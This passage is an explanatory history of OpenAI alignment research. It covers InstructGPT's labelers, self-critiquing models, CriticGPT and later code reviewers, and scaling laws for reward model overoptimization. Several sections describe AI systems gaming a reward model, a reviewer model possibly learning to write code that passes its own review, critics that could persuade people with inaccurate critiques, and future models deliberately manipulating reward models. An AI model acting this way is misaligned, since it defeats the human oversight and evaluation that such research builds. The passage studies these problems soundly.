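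OpenAI also argued that so little training could not have taught the model much, and that fine-tuning instead "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users could bring out only with clever prompts. The results with few-shot prompts fit this account, because a good prompt alone closed part of the gap. The same 2 percent of extra computing also made a commercial product considerably more useful, which later became a central point in the dispute over whether this was safety work at all.

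### Whose preferences the model learned

All the preference results depend on the judgment of a few dozen contractors, who agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

A simple calculation gives a feel for the number. Suppose that for every pair of answers, each labeler independently has the same probability $p$ of choosing the more popular one. Two labelers agree if both choose it or both reject it, so

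$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73,$$

which gives a $p$ of about 0.84. A single labeler would then go against the majority about one time in six. Real disagreement is less even than this. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer on the right subject to one on the wrong subject, while a joke or a political question may divide labelers down the middle. Because the team usually paid for only one judgment per comparison, the reward model received a minority opinion in the same form as a unanimous one.

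The 73 percent agreement rate does not show that labelers were careless. OpenAI's researchers had agreed with each other just as often in the 2020 summary study, and the new labelers hired for the InstructGPT test agreed 77 percent of the time. But the figure does not separate disagreements caused by slips of attention from those caused by sincere differences in taste or values. Averaging more judgments per comparison would reduce the effect of slips, but where labelers sincerely differ, averaging produces a model that suits the majority. Ouyang and colleagues questioned whether that is always desirable. If a text mainly affects a minority group, for instance, they thought the judgments of labelers from that group might deserve more weight.

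Labelers also worked for pay, under written instructions, for the company that would sell the model, so their choices reflected, at least in part, what they thought OpenAI wanted them to prefer. They could not see where a prompt came from or what would happen to the answer. The customer who wrote the prompt was often not the person who would read the answer. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a company that wants its users to spend as much time as possible on its platform. The users may not want this, so a model aligned with that company's intentions could work against them.

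The experiment with new labelers answers only a small part of this question, by showing that the model had not merely learned the quirks of the people who trained it. But the new labelers came from the same hiring sites and did the same job for the same employer, so their agreement is weak evidence about the public and even weaker evidence about people who do not speak English. OpenAI acknowledged that training on English instructions had biased the model toward the cultural values of English speakers.

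As one way forward, the team proposed models that can take on the preferences of a particular group, so that each community could use a version it endorses. It would still be hard to decide who defines the groups, and a model that suits its own users may still affect other people. The team also cited the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who distinguishes between aligning a system with people's instructions, intentions, interests and values, among other things. For example, a smoker who asks for help finding cheap cigarettes has an intention that conflicts with their interests. For simplicity, Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT to follow users' intentions.

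### The models that customers received

When OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022, it made the model the default on its API, so customers who did not choose a model got one trained with human feedback. The company had tested earlier versions with selected customers in 2021, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic*.

*Our approach to alignment research*, published that August, reported that some customers found InstructGPT's answers significantly less creative than those of the pretrained models. The team's evaluations had not measured this. Labelers judged individual answers, so a model could win every comparison while writing the same competent story each time, which would not help a novelist who wanted ten different ideas.

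Customers also waited months to learn how the models on the API differed from the ones in the paper. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI said it had trained the API models with a "similar but slightly different" method and promised to describe it later. The description appeared in an index of models for researchers, which one forum commenter dates to October 2022. The index lists text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, two of the main InstructGPT models on the API, as trained with a method called FeedME.

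FeedME is a form of supervised fine-tuning. According to a commenter on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI collected answers written by its models, kept those that labelers gave the top rating of 7 out of 7, and trained a model to imitate them along with answers written by people. People still decide what the model learns, but only by selecting examples. No reward model scores the new model's own attempts, and the model never learns from answers people disliked. OpenAI did use PPO for a later model, text-davinci-003.

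Many researchers had assumed that text-davinci-002 was the model from the paper, and some had studied it to learn about the effects of RLHF. In 2025, people were still disputing whether OpenAI was to blame, in a forum discussion titled *OpenAI lied about SFT vs. RLHF*. One participant thought the company had not lied, but that anyone who did not read its documentation very carefully could easily make the mistake, and that OpenAI as an organization had done little to correct it. Another replied that practically everybody had made the mistake and that the company had been extremely misleading for ten months.

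The footnote was accurate but limited, so "lied" is too strong. Still, "slightly different" was a poor description of a method that used no reinforcement learning, since the announcement presented reinforcement learning from human feedback as the core technique. Ouyang and colleagues listed among their achievements that they had validated alignment techniques in the real world with customers, but because of this difference, customers had mostly tested the value of human feedback data. For the same reason, the customers' complaint about creativity, made while text-davinci-002 was the leading model on the API, is not evidence that PPO was at fault.

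## Training models to criticize answers, June 2022

InstructGPT's labelers relied only on their own reading when they ranked answers, so training could reward errors they overlooked. In June 2022 the alignment team published *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), which tried to help labelers notice more flaws. The team trained models to write critiques, comments that each point out a flaw in an answer, and measured whether labelers found more flaws when they had these critiques. Jeff Wu, Long Ouyang and Jan Leike, who had worked on the book summaries, were among the paper's seven authors.

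The approach depends on critiques being easier to judge than answers. A labeler might need ten minutes to discover that a summary blames the wrong minister for a scandal, but much less time to confirm the error after reading a critique that names the right one.

Saunders and colleagues relate this to the analogy with the theory of computation that Irving and colleagues had used for debate. In this analogy, a person working alone can settle problems in the class NP. A trained critic's help lets them settle problems one level higher, which ask whether there is an answer nobody could validly object to. A further model that criticizes critiques would add another level.

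### One summary, five tasks

The model's basic task was to summarize what a short story, a Wikipedia article or a web page said about one topic. In one example, the narrator of a story remembers a quiet king who took him on adventures, and the last words reveal that the king is Steve, from the video game Minecraft. The first answer to a question about the story's setting describes a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the answer should mention the video game, and a revised answer does so.

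The team built four more tasks around these summaries:

| Task | What the model produces | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | An answer to a question about the passage | 6,235 |
| Critiqueability | Yes or no: does this answer contain a flaw? | 31,279 |
| Critique | A comment that points out a flaw in this answer | 15,277 |
| Helpfulness | Yes or no: is this critique valid and helpful? | 41,724 |
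| Refinement | A better version of this answer | 14,323 |

In half of the refinement examples, the model also saw a critique that the new version had to address.

Labelers produced the data in three rounds. They first wrote questions and summaries, and a model learned to summarize from them. Next, they criticized and corrected that model's summaries, and a second model learned from their critiques. Finally, they judged the second model's critiques.

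The final models learned all five tasks through supervised fine-tuning on a mix of examples from every task. Saunders and colleagues used a single model as both summarizer and critic instead of training a separate critic. Because a single model has the same abilities in both roles, they expected it to be able to recognize as a critic any mistake it could recognize as a summarizer.

For the yes-or-no tasks, the team used the model's probabilities instead of its one-word reply. If the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the score was 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. The team could then sort critiques by how helpful the model predicted they would be. They needed some sorting because the model had to write a critique even when the answer was perfect.

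### Labelers with and without critiques

For the main experiment, the team chose passages of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, longer than those in the training data, so that assistance would make more of a difference. For each question, the best model wrote one answer and a labeler wrote two, an honest one and a misleading one with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw.

Each question had three answers and six labelers. Each labeler saw only one answer, and for each answer one labeler worked alone while another had the model's help. All six had instructions to list as many flaws as they could think of, reading only as much of the passage as they needed, and they had no time limit. The assisted labelers also saw eight critiques from the best model, minus any duplicates, with the highest helpfulness scores first. They could copy a critique into their own list with one click and then edit it.

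Labelers who saw the model's critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than labelers working alone. They found at least one flaw in 78 percent of the model's answers, compared with 54 percent for unassisted labelers. The mean rating of these answers fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the flaws that assisted labelers listed came from the critiques, and they edited only 15 percent of the critiques they used.

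The models' critiques did not save labelers time, since those who found more flaws also spent longer writing them down. In an earlier trial, labelers without critiques spent 6.3 minutes per answer and found 0.74 flaws on average. With four critiques they spent 5.8 minutes and found 1.06 flaws, and with eight they spent 6.3 minutes and found 1.31.

Most of the additional flaws were minor, and most were omissions, although labelers also found more serious flaws and more inaccuracies. It is easy to claim that a one-paragraph summary omits something, because it always does. *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a forum post by a former member of the team, gives a randomly chosen example. A model summarized an article about a cricket tournament and named the three teams, and its critique was that the answer should mention the winner. The former member could see how this critique would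 help a labeler, but found it unsatisfying because nobody had settled how much detail a summary should contain.

In RLHF, labelers also have to choose the better of two answers, which is a different task from listing flaws. The team had started with an experiment on comparisons, using the combined judgment of five unassisted labelers as the standard. Critiques written by people made a single labeler significantly more accurate. Critiques written by the model had a small effect that could have been due to chance, though labelers worked faster. A clear result would have needed far more labeling, so the team turned to flaw-finding, where the effect of assistance was easier to measure. The published results show that critiques help labelers find flaws, but it remains unclear how much they improve the comparisons used to train a reward model.

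### Flaws planted on purpose

A longer list of flaws could also mean that assisted labelers had lowered their standards. They saw eight ready-made critiques, each with a button to accept it, so some may have accepted critiques that merely sounded right. Saunders and colleagues could not rule this out by counting critiques, because a false critique of a good answer can look like a valid critique of a bad one.

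The misleading answers helped show whether a model's critiques led labelers to real flaws. The labeler who planted a flaw also wrote down the critique that would expose it, and later checked whether the other labelers' critiques covered it. Eight plausible but false complaints from a model might lengthen a labeler's list, but they would not help anyone find the planted flaw.

One misleading answer concerned the duties of Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs. The honest version mentioned preventing offenses by the police service and ministry staff. The labeler who wrote the misleading version changed "police service" to "judges", although nothing in the passage gave the ministry authority over judges. The labeler working alone complained about two omissions and missed the change. One of the model's critiques pointed it out, and the assisted labeler accepted that critique.

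Over all the misleading answers, labelers found the planted flaw 27 percent of the time without help and 45 percent with it, each give or take 5 points. In their summary of the paper, Saunders and colleagues write that assisted labelers found these flaws "50% more often", but going from 27 to 45 percent is an increase of about 67 percent. OpenAI's announcement, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), gives the 50 percent figure only for flaws in model-written summaries and reports 27 and 45 percent for the planted flaws. Given the margins of error, a true increase of 50 percent would also fit the data.

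The labelers who wrote the misleading answers also judged whether each critique of those answers was valid. They accepted critiques from assisted and unassisted labelers at similar rates, 71 and 73 percent. Because assisted labelers wrote more critiques, the number of valid critiques per answer rose from 0.62 without assistance to 0.96 with it.

Even with help, labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws. Every answer in this part of the experiment contained a flaw, so the detection rate does not measure how often a false critique would make a labeler mark down a good answer. Finding a flaw did not always change the rating. Both labelers gave the Azerbaijan answer 5 out of 7. In another case, an assisted labeler noted that an answer misidentified which parent soldiers had taken away, called the error critical, and still rated the answer 7, the score for a perfect answer.

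The former team member considered the test with planted flaws the cleanest in the paper and thought the study was probably the best published example of AI helping people evaluate AI outputs in a realistic setting. The post calls the results a "promising sign of life" but "not yet a convincing demonstration" that the approach would work for alignment in practice.

### Do critics keep up with better answers?

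Better models make fewer obvious mistakes, so their answers are harder to criticize. Under 15 percent of the weakest model's summaries had no flaw that labelers could find, compared with over 30 percent of the strongest model's. If models' ability to criticize had grown more slowly than their ability to write, critics of this kind would have become less useful with every new model.

Saunders and colleagues compared five models and found that larger ones were more likely to write helpful critiques of their own flawed summaries. The best model's critiques were helpful more often than those of a model trained in the style of InstructGPT, but much less often than critiques written by people. The researchers did not claim that the trend with model size would continue, and they did not know whether it would hold after reinforcement learning.

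Large models could also use critiques to improve their summaries without a person's help. The best way to use critiques was to write eight, pick the one with the highest helpfulness score and revise the summary to address it. People preferred the large models' revisions to the original summaries about 60 percent of the time, while small models hardly improved their summaries. But a large model did about as well or better by writing eight revisions without any critique and keeping the one it scored as least likely to contain a flaw.

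### Flaws the models did not put into words

A model may assign a high probability to an answer being flawed and still fail to write a critique that identifies the flaw. Saunders and colleagues wanted to measure how often this happened, because a critic that detects a problem without explaining it is of little use to a labeler. They compared three abilities on one scale: generating answers (G), discriminating between good and bad answers (D), and writing critiques that let a person do the same (C).

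The researchers measured the model's ability to write answers (G), tell which are flawed (D), and critique them (C) by the quality of the answers each ability produces. G is the average quality of a single answer. For D, the model writes two answers and keeps the one it considers less likely to be flawed. For C, the model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges the critiques, and the answer with the less serious valid critique is chosen.

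Suppose that 40 percent of a model's answers are flawless, so G is 40 percent. A perfect discriminator fails to deliver a flawless answer only if both answers are flawed. If the two answers are independent, it succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.4)^2 = 0.64.$$

If the model's critiques expose only half of the flawed answers, and the person rejects every false critique, C can be calculated as follows. Both answers are flawless 16 percent of the time, and exactly one is flawless 48 percent of the time. In half of those mixed pairs, a critique exposes the flawed answer. In the other half, the person guesses and is right half the time. The person therefore chooses correctly in three-quarters of the mixed pairs, which adds 36 percentage points to the 16, so C is 52 percent. The 12-point gap between C and D measures how far the model's critiques fall short of its ability to recognize flaws.

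On real summaries, the models were better at judging whether a summary was flawed than at writing critiques that helped people find the flaws. They seemed to detect flaws that they did not describe, and the gap between the two abilities stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. Showing people eight critiques instead of one narrowed the gap but did not appear to close it.

The team also tried four tasks in which a program could check every answer and critique. The gap was positive for logic puzzles but negative for adding six-digit numbers and for multiple-choice reading questions. A negative gap is possible because C includes an outside check. A model can propose a flaw it is unsure about, and the person or program will reject it if it is wrong, but the discriminator has no such check. The gap seemed to shrink on most of these tasks as models got larger, but it grew on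 the reading questions, so there was no general sign that larger models would close it.

The researchers put "know" in quotation marks, and a discriminator may not literally know about a particular flaw. It can sometimes use unrelated clues. It might, for example, recognize the style of a labeler whose answers often have problems. Some of the gap may therefore reflect good guessing by the discriminator rather than flaws the critic failed to report.

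Such a gap still matters for training. If a model produces a bad answer but cannot explain what is wrong with it, labelers who rely on its critiques may reward that answer. Further training would then favor answers whose flaws are hard to explain.

The team also tested whether critiques could replace direct judgments in a two-step debate, in which one model answers, another criticizes, and the answer counts as good only if the critique is unhelpful. The model had to pick the honest answer from pairs of one honest and one misleading answer. Predicting directly whether an answer was flawed worked better than using the helpfulness score of the model's best critique, no matter how many critiques it wrote. This may be because the helpfulness score did not measure how serious a flaw was, and so favored valid but trivial complaints.

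Saunders and colleagues thought their task was too easy to show the full value of assistance. People needed only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, so there was little room for improvement, and good results might not carry over to harder tasks. They also had no objective standard for a good summary. Two labelers agreed about which critique was more helpful only about 75 percent of the time, no more often than they agreed about answers.

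OpenAI trained the models only with supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, so they were unlikely to write critiques that no labeler would have written. This limited how good the critiques could be, but probably also made them safer to rely on, because the training didn't reward critiques for persuading people.

### Critics for computer code

Two years later, OpenAI trained critics with reinforcement learning. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviewed code written by ChatGPT. Most of its training data came from planted flaws, which the 2022 study had used mainly for testing.

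Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if reporting it in a code review. They also checked that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, so that the bugs weren't too easy to find. Contractors then ranked several critiques of each altered program. Because they knew where at least one bug was, they could tell which critiques had missed it. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings, then used it to train CriticGPT with PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

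CriticGPT also chose among 28 possible critiques of each program by adding a bonus for length to the reward model's score. A larger bonus led to more comments, which identified more real bugs but also more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between the two would be best for training another model.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human critiques 63 percent of the time for naturally occurring bugs and more than 80 percent of the time for planted bugs. The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. They did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and sometimes because they did not know a particular software library.

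OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that reviewers who worked with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than reviewers working alone, and did better 60 percent of the time. They were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone, but they removed some of its false alarms. They still reported more invented bugs than reviewers without help.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that one labeler had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, they showed the answer and critique to another person, who in 24 percent of cases found a flaw serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second person gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6 percent of the time. The difference between these figures does not isolate the effect of assistance. Some of it may come from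 CriticGPT's skill at selecting bad answers, and some from its critiques' influence on the reviewers.

The study did not test whether a model trained on the assisted judgments would write better code, because that would have been too expensive. McAleese and colleagues pointed out that a critic could consistently bias the judgments, which could make training worse.

By December 2025 OpenAI was using a newer critic in its daily work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer built into the company's Codex models. It can read a whole codebase and run programs, whereas CriticGPT was given only short pieces of code. In October 2025 it reviewed more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI.

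Its designers accepted that it would miss some bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. They wanted it to make comments with a high value of

$$pS - V - (1-p)F.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the comment is correct, $S$ is the time a correct comment saves, $V$ is the time it takes to check a comment, and $F$ is the additional time lost to a false alarm. Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 70 percent chance of being correct then saves 26 minutes on average, but one with a 30 percent chance wastes 6. For checks during training, where a false alarm wastes nobody's attention, Trębacz and colleagues prefer a critic that catches as many possible errors as it can.

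At OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments. This is good evidence that they found the comments useful, though a programmer may follow a mistaken suggestion, and the figure doesn't count bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues warned that teams might start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

The same underlying model writes and reviews code, so it might learn to write code that passes its own review. There is no clean way to measure this directly. As a rough check, OpenAI compares how often programmers act on the reviewer's comments. They acted on 46 percent of comments on code written entirely by Codex and 53 percent of comments on code written by people, and the company considered the reviewer similarly effective on both. But when the reviewer had less computing time, its performance fell faster on Codex's code than on human code.

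### When the critic can mislead

A critic can mislead people by inventing a flaw or by leaving out a real one. Either can happen by accident, as CriticGPT's false alarms show, but a critic trained to score well with a reward model could also learn to write convincing but inaccurate critiques. Whether the critiques still help then depends largely on how carefully people check them.

Evidence from people working with a fallible model is discouraging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could consult a model that they knew was usually but not always right. They answered 55 percent correctly on their own and 71 percent after talking to the model, slightly less than the 75 percent they would have scored by always accepting its first answer.

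Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which gave them objections to whichever answer it preferred. This did not significantly raise their overall accuracy, but it did help when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs confirmation. In a second study, participants became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

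Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed a more encouraging experiment from 2022, in which people with a model's help had outperformed both unaided people and the model alone. They found that the assisted people had probably done better partly because they knew facts the model didn't. That advantage should shrink as models learn more.

A 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues came closer to deliberate deception. Judges heard from a single adviser told to argue for one answer, which was wrong half the time. They agreed more often with stronger advisers, and their accuracy fell as a result. Defending a wrong answer is not quite the same as criticizing a right one, but in both cases a one-sided argument becomes more dangerous as the arguer improves.

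By 2026 researchers had begun to identify when critiques help, though they used AI models as judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming and logic problems and defended its solutions. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. In three of the five pairs of strong and weak models tested, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

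In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and it did not help. After a critic gave its opinion, the judges also checked solutions for themselves much less often, and treated the opinion as evidence instead of a claim to verify. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest testing whether a critic is better than the judge, and whether the judge will check its claims, before relying on it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the critics in this experiment were free to give their honest view.

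Critiques may also pull reviewers toward the same opinion. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people read the same AI-written critique of a conference paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original ratings had been 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial is too small to show that the critique caused the agreement, but it illustrates why averaging several assisted judgments may not remove a critic's errors.

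If models replace the human reviewers, they bring their own weaknesses. *Tampered ML* (2026) tests whether leading models can judge plans for machine learning experiments. A model compares two proposals that differ only by one planted flaw. The models missed many flaws, and their choices depended partly on which proposal came first. They also favored detailed, conventional plans even when the flaw was in those details. Real proposals are harder to review because they may have several interacting weaknesses and come without a sound version for comparison.

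## What happens when a reward model is pushed too hard

Better critiques can improve the judgments a reward model learns from, but the reward model will still score some answers too highly. Training a policy against those scores makes such answers more common. In reward overoptimization, the score keeps rising while real quality falls, as Stiennon and colleagues had observed with summaries in 2020. In 2022, OpenAI researchers measured how soon this happens and what delays it.

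OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post from April 2022, presents the problem as an example of an adage from economics: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The true objective might be how helpful an answer is, which takes a person some effort to judge. The reward model's score is a proxy that is easier to obtain, and the post explains how to track the true objective while optimizing the proxy.

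### How far a policy has moved

OpenAI measured how much a policy had been optimized by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original policy. This is the logarithm in InstructGPT's KL penalty, averaged over all the new policy's answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For example, sampling from a model until an answer falls in the top 1 percent gives a distribution of answers that is −log 0.01, or about 4.6 nats, from the original.

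Best-of-*n* selection, which WebGPT used with 64 answers per question, resembles keeping the top 1/*n* of answers, so a natural guess for its divergence is log *n*. The exact formula is

$$\text{KL}_{\text{bon}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For large *n* this is almost 1 nat less than the guess, because the best of 100 answers falls outside the top 1 percent more than a third of the time. WebGPT's 64 answers correspond to about 3.2 nats. In projects such as summarization, OpenAI had typically reached about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-*n* would need about 60,000 answers per question to reach 10 nats.

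The post also explains how to test many values of *n* with little computation. Suppose the reward model has ranked five answers and the researchers want to estimate the average true score of best-of-2. The five answers form ten pairs. The top answer wins four of them, the second wins three, the third two and the fourth one. The estimate is 0.4 times the true score of the top answer, plus 0.3 times that of the second, and so on. The same five answers also give estimates for best-of-3 and best-of-4.

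### A reward model in place of people

OpenAI's larger study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), followed in October. It relied on the alignment team's data and on feedback from Jan Leike and Jeff Wu, but it was not clearly a project of that team, and the paper gives the three researchers' affiliation only as OpenAI. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was the lead author of the 2017 paper on PPO. From 2022 he co-led the post-training team, which developed models for ChatGPT and the API, according to Stanford HAI's *John Schulman*. Jacob Hilton worked on RLHF, scaling laws and interpretability at OpenAI, according to *Jacob Hilton*, a profile from MATS, a training program for alignment researchers. He now directs the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. Leo Gao used the announcement of the paper to recruit people for experiments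 on alignment theory.

The researchers needed many judgments because the effects are small and every point on a curve requires its own measurement. Paying people for all of them would have cost too much, so the researchers used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of human judges. In the experiment, a good answer is by definition one that this "gold" model scores highly.

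The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one with the higher gold score. Gao and colleagues set aside a tenth of these pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. These proxy models learned about the gold scores only through comparisons, just as an ordinary reward model learns about people's preferences. The researchers then optimized a policy against a proxy, by best-of-*n* or by PPO, and scored the results with the gold model, but didn't use those scores in training. Most of the policies had 1.2 billion parameters and had first been trained on InstructGPT's written answers.

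One of the prompts was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? As *n* grew, best-of-*n* selected these answers:

| *n* | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score cannot fall here, because the answer with the highest proxy score is chosen. The gold score fluctuates on a single question, but averaged over many questions it rises smoothly and then falls.

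### The two curves

KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues plotted their results against its square root, $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$. They set the average gold score of the original policy to zero and found that two simple formulas fitted the gold score $R$ of the optimized policy:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

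For best-of-*n*, $\alpha$ is how steeply the score climbs at first, and $\beta$ is how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the reward model.

With $\alpha$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 0.25, values chosen only for illustration, the best-of-*n* curve is $d - 0.25d^2$. It peaks where its slope, $1 - 0.5d$, reaches zero, at $d$ = 2. This corresponds to 4 nats, or about 147 answers per question.

| Answers per question | KL in nats | *d* | Gold score |
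|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing among 60,000 answers is hardly better than choosing among four. Most of the benefit comes early, and the curve is so flat near its peak that stopping at 64 or at 1,000 loses little of it.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. With $\alpha$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 0.5, again for illustration, the peak is at $d$ = 2.7, or about 7.4 nats. The gold score returns to its starting value only at about 55 nats. The decline is slower than for best-of-*n* because $\log d$ grows more slowly than $d$.

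Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them from a theory, so a good fit alone would prove little. The evidence is better for the best-of-*n* formula, which they chose when they had data only up to *n* = 1,000, about 6 nats, and which then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right for very small amounts of training, because it implies an infinitely steep climb at the start. A version without this flaw made worse predictions at larger distances.

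The same rise and fall appears in newer methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits their results well, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. A quadratic in $d$, like the best-of-*n* formula, fit about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the overall pattern, which seems general.

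### Larger reward models and more comparisons

The gold score peaked higher with a larger proxy model. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use a single value of $\alpha$ for every size, with only $\beta$ falling as the reward model grew. A developer could therefore train several small reward models and use them to estimate how much optimization against a larger one would be possible before the gold score began to fall.

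The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gave better answers at the start than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same distance. The researchers had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model's errors sooner. They tested only these two sizes, so a trend could still exist.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693, on the measure used to train reward models, and after 2,000 comparisons the loss was still 0.686. Going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered it only to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

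The 2022 data did not yield a clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score a proxy could deliver grew roughly as

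$$\sqrt{\log M}.$$

This grows very slowly. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, the square root of the logarithm rises by only about 40 percent.

Aouad and colleagues model an answer's quality as a random draw from a bell curve and estimate how much a set of comparisons can help in picking a good one. If $K$ is the allowed KL divergence and $M$ is the number of comparisons, the possible gain is limited by the smaller of $K$ and a term that grows like log $M$. With few comparisons, letting the policy move far from the original therefore brings no further gain and may make the results worse. They recommend raising the KL limit in step with log $M$.

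In the experiments, the formula clearly fitted better than growth proportional to $M$ or to its square root. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over plain $\log M$ is weaker. For the smallest proxy, the two fitted about equally well, and with noisy labels $\log M$ fitted slightly better. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-*n* and a calculation that approximates ideal reinforcement learning by reweighting existing answers. They did not train policies or use human judgments.

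### Does a KL penalty help?

Overoptimization sets in as the policy moves away from its starting point. In the 2022 experiments, a KL penalty limited this movement, but at a given distance, policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score. The penalty raised only the proxy score, which widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues compared its effect to stopping the training early, and they left it out of their other experiments.

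This finding is compatible with the poor ratings that InstructGPT's labelers gave a model trained without a KL penalty. If training runs for a fixed time, a penalty can keep the policy from drifting past the peak, but ending the run sooner might have worked as well. Gao and colleagues also warned that their finding could depend heavily on the training settings.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, since a policy can change in many ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. The two methods looked much more alike when measured by the proxy score, and reinforcement learning eventually reached the higher gold score.

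Fresh judgments may help more than a penalty. If researchers divide the training into $k$ equal stretches and train a new reward model before each, the formula predicts an additional gain of

$$\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k.$$

In the earlier example, four stretches over a total distance of 2.7 would add about 1.9 to a peak of 1.4. This assumes that every new reward model has the same coefficients and that the distances can be added together. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption. They expected the rule to fail once the stretches became too short.

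### Why the gold score falls

Random errors in the reward model explain part of the shortfall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves of equal width centered on zero. An answer with a proxy score of 2 then has an expected gold score of 1, because on average half of the proxy score is noise. An answer with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold score of 2. High proxy scores therefore overstate the gold score, but this kind of noise cannot make the gold score turn downward, because the expected gold score still rises with the proxy score.

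Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers are always better in the data, the reward model may keep raising its score as answers get longer. Optimization then produces answers longer than any in the data, where the rule no longer holds. The researchers had seen policies trained on InstructGPT's data write very long answers to questions that called for short ones. On this view, a larger reward model has a smaller $\beta$ because its scores stay more accurate on unfamiliar text.

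One reader of *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a forum summary posted by Gao, doubted that such effects each correspond so neatly to one coefficient. The reply conceded that the division is blurry, except for simple noise. Another reader asked whether a simpler reward model, less fitted to its data, would solve the problem in general. The reply was that it would probably help a lot but would fail whenever the simplest rule that fits the data is a bad one.

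None of the policies in these experiments could deliberately manipulate a reward model. Gao and colleagues thought future systems might be able to, and that the paper's curves might then no longer apply.

### What a gold model leaves out

The main limit of the design is that only the gold model defines quality. It scored "pothole" above "sponge" as an answer to the riddle, and in the experiment this counts as an improvement, although most people would presumably choose "sponge".

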